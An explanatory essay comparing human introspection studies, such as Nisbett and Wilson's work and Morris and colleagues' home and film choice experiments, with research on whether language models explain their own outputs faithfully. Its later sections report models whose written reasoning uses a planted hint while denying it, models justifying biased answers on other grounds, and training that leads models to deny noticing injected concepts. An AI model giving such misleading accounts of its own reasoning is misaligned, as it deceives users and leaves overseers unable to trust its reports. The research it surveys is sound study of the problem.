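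An attribute weight is how much one feature counts in a person's choices. In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 9 × feature 9)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.49. Home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.48. She therefore narrowly prefers A.

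People often use shortcuts instead, and Morris and colleagues tested for three:

- **Using one attribute:** someone who looks only at size chooses A.
- **Weighting attributes equally:** someone who counts size and kitchen the same chooses B.
- **Ignoring margins:** someone who notes only which home is better on each feature, and not by how much, treats A's lead on size as decisive, given these weights.

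The three shortcuts, their combinations and the full calculation make six possible methods. Morris and colleagues used a computer program to find which method and weights best explained each person's 100 choices. When they tested the program on simulated choosers, it identified the correct shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

They then correlated each participant's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first home study, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the film study. Participants were less accurate about their method. In the three studies, 35%, 36% and 47% named it correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

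These correlations are higher than those in most earlier research on similar choices. A 1971 review of studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists found "serious discrepancies" between the weights people reported and the weights they used. Morris and colleagues argue that the older research underestimated people because it assumed that everyone made the full calculation, which only 40% of their participants did. Specialists also expected lower correlations. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. But the scientists' average prediction for the share of participants who would name their method correctly, 36%, was almost exactly right.

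Morris and colleagues had new participants act as observers, each paired with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, clicked on the same options, and answered the same questions about how the person had decided. This is a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson proposed, since their observers needed only a general description. Unlike the original choosers, observers also earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

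### How much of the advantage is introspection?

About half of the people in the home studies used a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the average correlations only a little, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so they don't explain the high scores. But they may have been reporting a plan they made at the start, such as taking the bigger home every time, and Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted that people know their own plans.

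Some of the choosers' advantage may also come from private knowledge rather than from observing their choices. A woman who has always hated small kitchens can say that the kitchen mattered without remembering any of the 100 decisions. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that trained stockbrokers and clinicians could probably have stated their weights before making any judgements.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have known their own tastes better. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race did no better either. The result for observers is weak evidence, since two people of the same age and background can easily have different tastes. A more direct check would be to ask people for their weights before their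 first choice. If those answers matched the fitted weights as well as the later reports did, the later reports would be no evidence that people had observed themselves choosing.

The conditions also favoured accurate reports. The table listed every attribute the researchers later asked about. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to explain it. Outside the laboratory, people choosing a home rarely see its features in a table, and Morris and colleagues accept that influences may be harder to notice when they are not stated explicitly.

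These results are compatible with the stocking study because they concern a different kind of influence. A home's size is a visible and sensible reason for choosing it, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such causes correctly. They counted an item's position in a row among what they called the mechanics of judgement, along with the order in which people see things and contrasts with what they had just seen. Morris and colleagues did not ask about such influences. They randomised which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant could therefore have reported her weights perfectly without knowing that she tended to choose the option on the right in close calls.

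People may also correct for influences they notice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that shoppers who knew about the position effect would try to overcome it, as would people who knew that a teacher's warmth was affecting how they judged his accent. If so, the biases psychologists still find will tend to be the ones people can't report.

The 2025 results do count against another part of the 1977 theory. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would generally be no more accurate than observers, even when they were right. But people choosing homes and films were clearly more accurate about their own choices than observers were, even though the observers had seen every choice. This makes people's own reports worth having, whether the advantage comes from introspection or from private knowledge of their tastes. Morris and colleagues suggest finding out which it is by using subtle visual cues known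 to change how people weigh attributes. Few people would have a theory about the effect of such a cue, so those who could report how it had changed their choices would probably have observed the change.

### When to trust a report

The timing and wording of a question affect what the answer can reveal. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out a model of verbal reports, which MacCoun summarises. On this model, a person's current thoughts stay briefly in short-term memory, and people can say them aloud as they occur without much changing how they do the task. But explaining those thoughts requires people to select and infer, which may alter their thinking. After a delay, people can report only the thoughts that reached long-term memory.

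Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended asking people to think aloud during a task, without telling them what to look for. They thought many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper were misdirected. For example, someone asked why they suppose they took more shock than average can answer without remembering what they were thinking. For interviews after the task, Ericsson and Simon preferred specific prompts, such as whether the person had used any subgoals.

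Peter White's 1980 experiment gives some support to asking people for their reasons early. His subjects judged a series of fictitious people, and those who explained each judgement immediately were more accurate about several of the traits than those who waited a week. Thinking aloud, however, doesn't seem to make people better at explaining themselves later. In MacCoun's experiment, students who had thought aloud were slightly less accurate afterwards, though the difference was not reliable. Thinking aloud is useful for the record it produces, but that record is incomplete, since a shopper might say that the last pair of stockings feels softer but won't say that she prefers it because it is last.

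Wilson continued to see firm limits to introspection. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) wrote that much of the mind is inaccessible "no matter how much people introspect", because of how the mind is built rather than because of repression. This claim is more moderate than the 1977 paper's third conclusion, which attributed even correct reports to theories, because it leaves room for people to know how they weigh a kitchen against a bedroom. Wilson and Dunn also suggested that people could learn about themselves by observing their own behaviour and considering how others see them, though they warned that both methods face major obstacles.

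People seem to have some sense of these limits but misjudge where they lie. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, found that students readily accepted that someone could make a decision without knowing why, but tended to agree that they could usually see what led to their own decisions if they paid attention. When Kozuch and Nichols described the word-pair experiment, students correctly expected its subjects to be unaware that "ocean-moon" had made them think of Tide. Other students heard about the shock experiment and wrongly expected most of its subjects to know that they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. Kozuch and Nichols suggest that people expect to be aware of an influence when it looks like a reason. The shock experiment is an unreliable test of these expectations, though, since critics doubt that its subjects blamed the pill at all.

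People also trust their own introspection more than they should. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe how people tend to see others as more prone to bias than themselves, a tendency made worse by the extra weight they give their own introspections about what influenced them. In the home and film studies, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and scores on self-insight questionnaires did not predict how accurate a person would be.

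An interviewer who wants to know how someone chose a flat should therefore ask during the choice if possible, or soon after it, and should begin with what the person looked at, compared and thought. Asking how much the rent, size and commute each mattered is likely to be more useful than asking "why this one?", and asking about several choices is better than asking about one. It also helps to ask the same questions of people who know only the general situation. If their answers match those of the person who chose, the interview may have collected only common beliefs about how people choose flats.

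Interviews are a poor way to study how position, order or the presence of other people influences choices. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether the position of stockings affects their sales should move them around and count the sales. Introspection has the same limitation. A manager who suspects that he favours the last candidate he interviews can't tell by introspection, but he can count how often he has hired the last candidate in the past.

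## Language models explaining their own outputs

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of human text to write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because that text is full of people explaining themselves, a model can give a convincing reason for an answer whether or not that reason describes how it produced the answer.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model replied that it had pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, it had applied a causal theory about people.

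Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it names what actually produced the output. Few explanations are obviously wrong, so researchers usually test faithfulness by introducing a cause of the output themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a close parallel to the stocking study in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They showed the models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified that answer in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this study as the founding demonstration that a prompt can influence a model's answer in ways its explanation omits.

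In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a different kind of mismatch. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It may have been responding as if asked to show how such sums are done. But its answer would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the model's own calculation.

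Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the answer. The working acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Some models' working denied the influence, much as the shoppers did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* quotes one that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

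Researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, so they can tell which individual answers the hint changed and therefore which explanations ought to mention it. Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which individual answers the cue had changed in their word-pair experiment.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 newer reasoning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because three methods of judging what counts as an acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Still,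 some newer models clearly acknowledge hints much more often than the two Anthropic tested.

Models also give misleading explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that lean towards one answer and then justify it on other grounds. For example, a model asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X may say yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Reasoning models also did this, though less than others.

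### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Unfaithful explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But a good explanation from an outsider might also have helped, so this result does not establish that models have privileged access to the causes of their own behaviour.

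In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict its own answers better than an observer could. They fine-tuned (further trained) one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seemed to have some information about itself that the second lacked. As Binder and colleagues acknowledged, the first model could have worked out its answer internally and then reported a feature of it. That would not require any information about what caused the answer.

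Researchers disagree about how much of an advantage a model needs before its self-report counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.0 Pro was running at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. It noted that its recent responses had been consistent and correctly guessed that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count such guesses as minimal introspection because the temperature shaped the text from which the model inferred it.

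In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, that a self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that some apparent successes fail this test. A guess about temperature probably fails it, since another model can read the same text and draw the same conclusion. The looser definition has a respectable history, because people also learn about themselves by watching what they do. But the stricter standard is better for deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because that decision depends on what the answer adds to watching the model's behaviour.

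In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about the causes of their choices. The team included Adam Morris, who had led the study of people choosing homes and films. They invented 100 characters, each with a different decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, in separate conversations where the models could not look back at any choices.

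The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights that best explained the choices they made after fine-tuning.

| Stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models are well-matched observers because they have the same general knowledge as the trained ones and lack only the new preferences. Their guesses were almost useless, since the weights behind those preferences were random and could not be worked out from common sense. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models were not just repeating memorised answers.

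The final correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in their first study of people choosing homes, although those people had not been trained to explain themselves. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may also have learned to describe his tastes without inspecting how they themselves choose. The same doubt arose about whether the people choosing homes were introspecting.

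Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn to make choices without learning to explain them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on a similar task and tested it during training. Early on, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the choices but never became good at describing them.

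Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. The overlap between the parts used for the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same parts in the same proportions). This is some evidence about where a report comes from, which accuracy alone cannot show, but so far it covers only invented preferences in a narrow setting.

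### Asking a model about an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey tested a model's self-reports by directly altering its internal state. A model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations produced by "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then inserted the concept into an unrelated conversation by adding this pattern to the model's activations.

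Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported the injection before writing the injected word. A model that wrote the word first could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some of its failures resemble the shoppers' denials. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

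An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that injections did not increase yes answers. In small open models, they do. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and found that a general drift towards yes explained all of the apparent detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found the same drift, but also asked models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, where a bias towards yes would not help. Models often answered correctly, at least when the injection was in an early layer.

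Detecting an injection is also different from identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Across layers, Qwen reported an injection in at most 53.9% of trials and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right word much less, especially for injections at later layers. This suggests many correct answers came from the injection pushing the word into the reply. Qwen was also suggestible. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

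Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern, in which a real signal that something is unusual is followed by a made-up account of what it is, to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The comparison is loose, because the 1977 paper doubted people's knowledge of their mental processes rather than of their mental content. Identification is also not always so poor. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed it before asking any questions. Reading the model's later layers directly, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". The signal weakened in the last layers, so the written answers could miss it. With no background information, the probability that the model answered yes after an injection was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document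 on how a model might detect such changes, while false alarms rose to 0.8%.

Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect the injection specifically. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too, and could not reliably distinguish the prompts from real injections even when offered "textual manipulation" as an answer. The models may have detected only that something was odd, which would still be information about their own state but falls well short of monitoring their own activations.

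Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the internals of Google's Gemma 3 27B and found evidence against the simplest version of the yes-bias explanation. In 23.3% of pairs drawn from the easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concepts triggered detection in both directions. If insertions worked only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, reversing one should push it towards "no". They also traced a mechanism in which early features respond to a disturbance and switch off later ones that otherwise produce a "no".

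Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to identify which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, or to answer "none". Average accuracy was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models' false-alarm rates were about 11%, 37% and 12%, respectively. One small group of components influenced whether the model reported a position, and another influenced which position it reported. When Zou and colleagues redirected the second group to a different position, the model tended to report that position instead.

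Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Given one altered and one unaltered run, their reports would pick out the altered one 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the alterations, a simple classifier using the same activations was right 95.8% and 75% of the time, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not convey. Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, which probably explains some of the difference. Their results show what models can do under favourable conditions rather than what they usually do.

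Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence that a model answers "why" questions accurately, because an inserted concept is closer to content than to process. A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread might still be unable to report why it chose option A.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A shopper explains her choice of stockings after making it, so her explanation cannot have influenced the choice. A reasoning model's working can influence its answer, because the model takes the working as input while composing the answer. The working is therefore closer to thinking aloud than to an interview afterwards. Young's keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress these mentions in their final answers, though final answers are also shorter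 and have less room for them.

The steps a model writes out are not always necessary to its answer, however. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual steps were necessary in 16 models. On sentiment and mathematics questions, the rate was below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on school mathematics. A low rate doesn't prove that the steps play no part in producing the answer, because a model may be able to redo a missing step on an easy problem.

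Researchers can also change a model's internal features and see how its answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a test in which experimenters asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers can't replace a shopper's belief about the knit of the stockings in the same way to see whether she picks a different pair.

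Such tests take a lot of work, and newer tools translate activations directly into English. Developers train these tools by checking whether a second network can rebuild the activations from the translation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can identify an internal state well enough to pass this check and still be wrong about what the state does. The translation therefore needs testing too. A cruder method is often enough. For example, a bank that wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a model's decision can change the postcode and run the application again.

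Another large difference is that models can be trained to explain themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internal workings and found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to report preferences they had invented for it. This also improved its reports of weights that nobody had taught it, raising the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71. The closest human equivalent is the guided interview in Petitmengin and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment, but the interviewer had no record of the true causes with which to correct people's answers.

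Training can also make self-reports less informative. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when developers train them to refuse certain requests. When they disabled the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusals, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing an injection may therefore be saying what its developers taught it to say about itself, much as a shopper may deny being influenced to avoid looking foolish.
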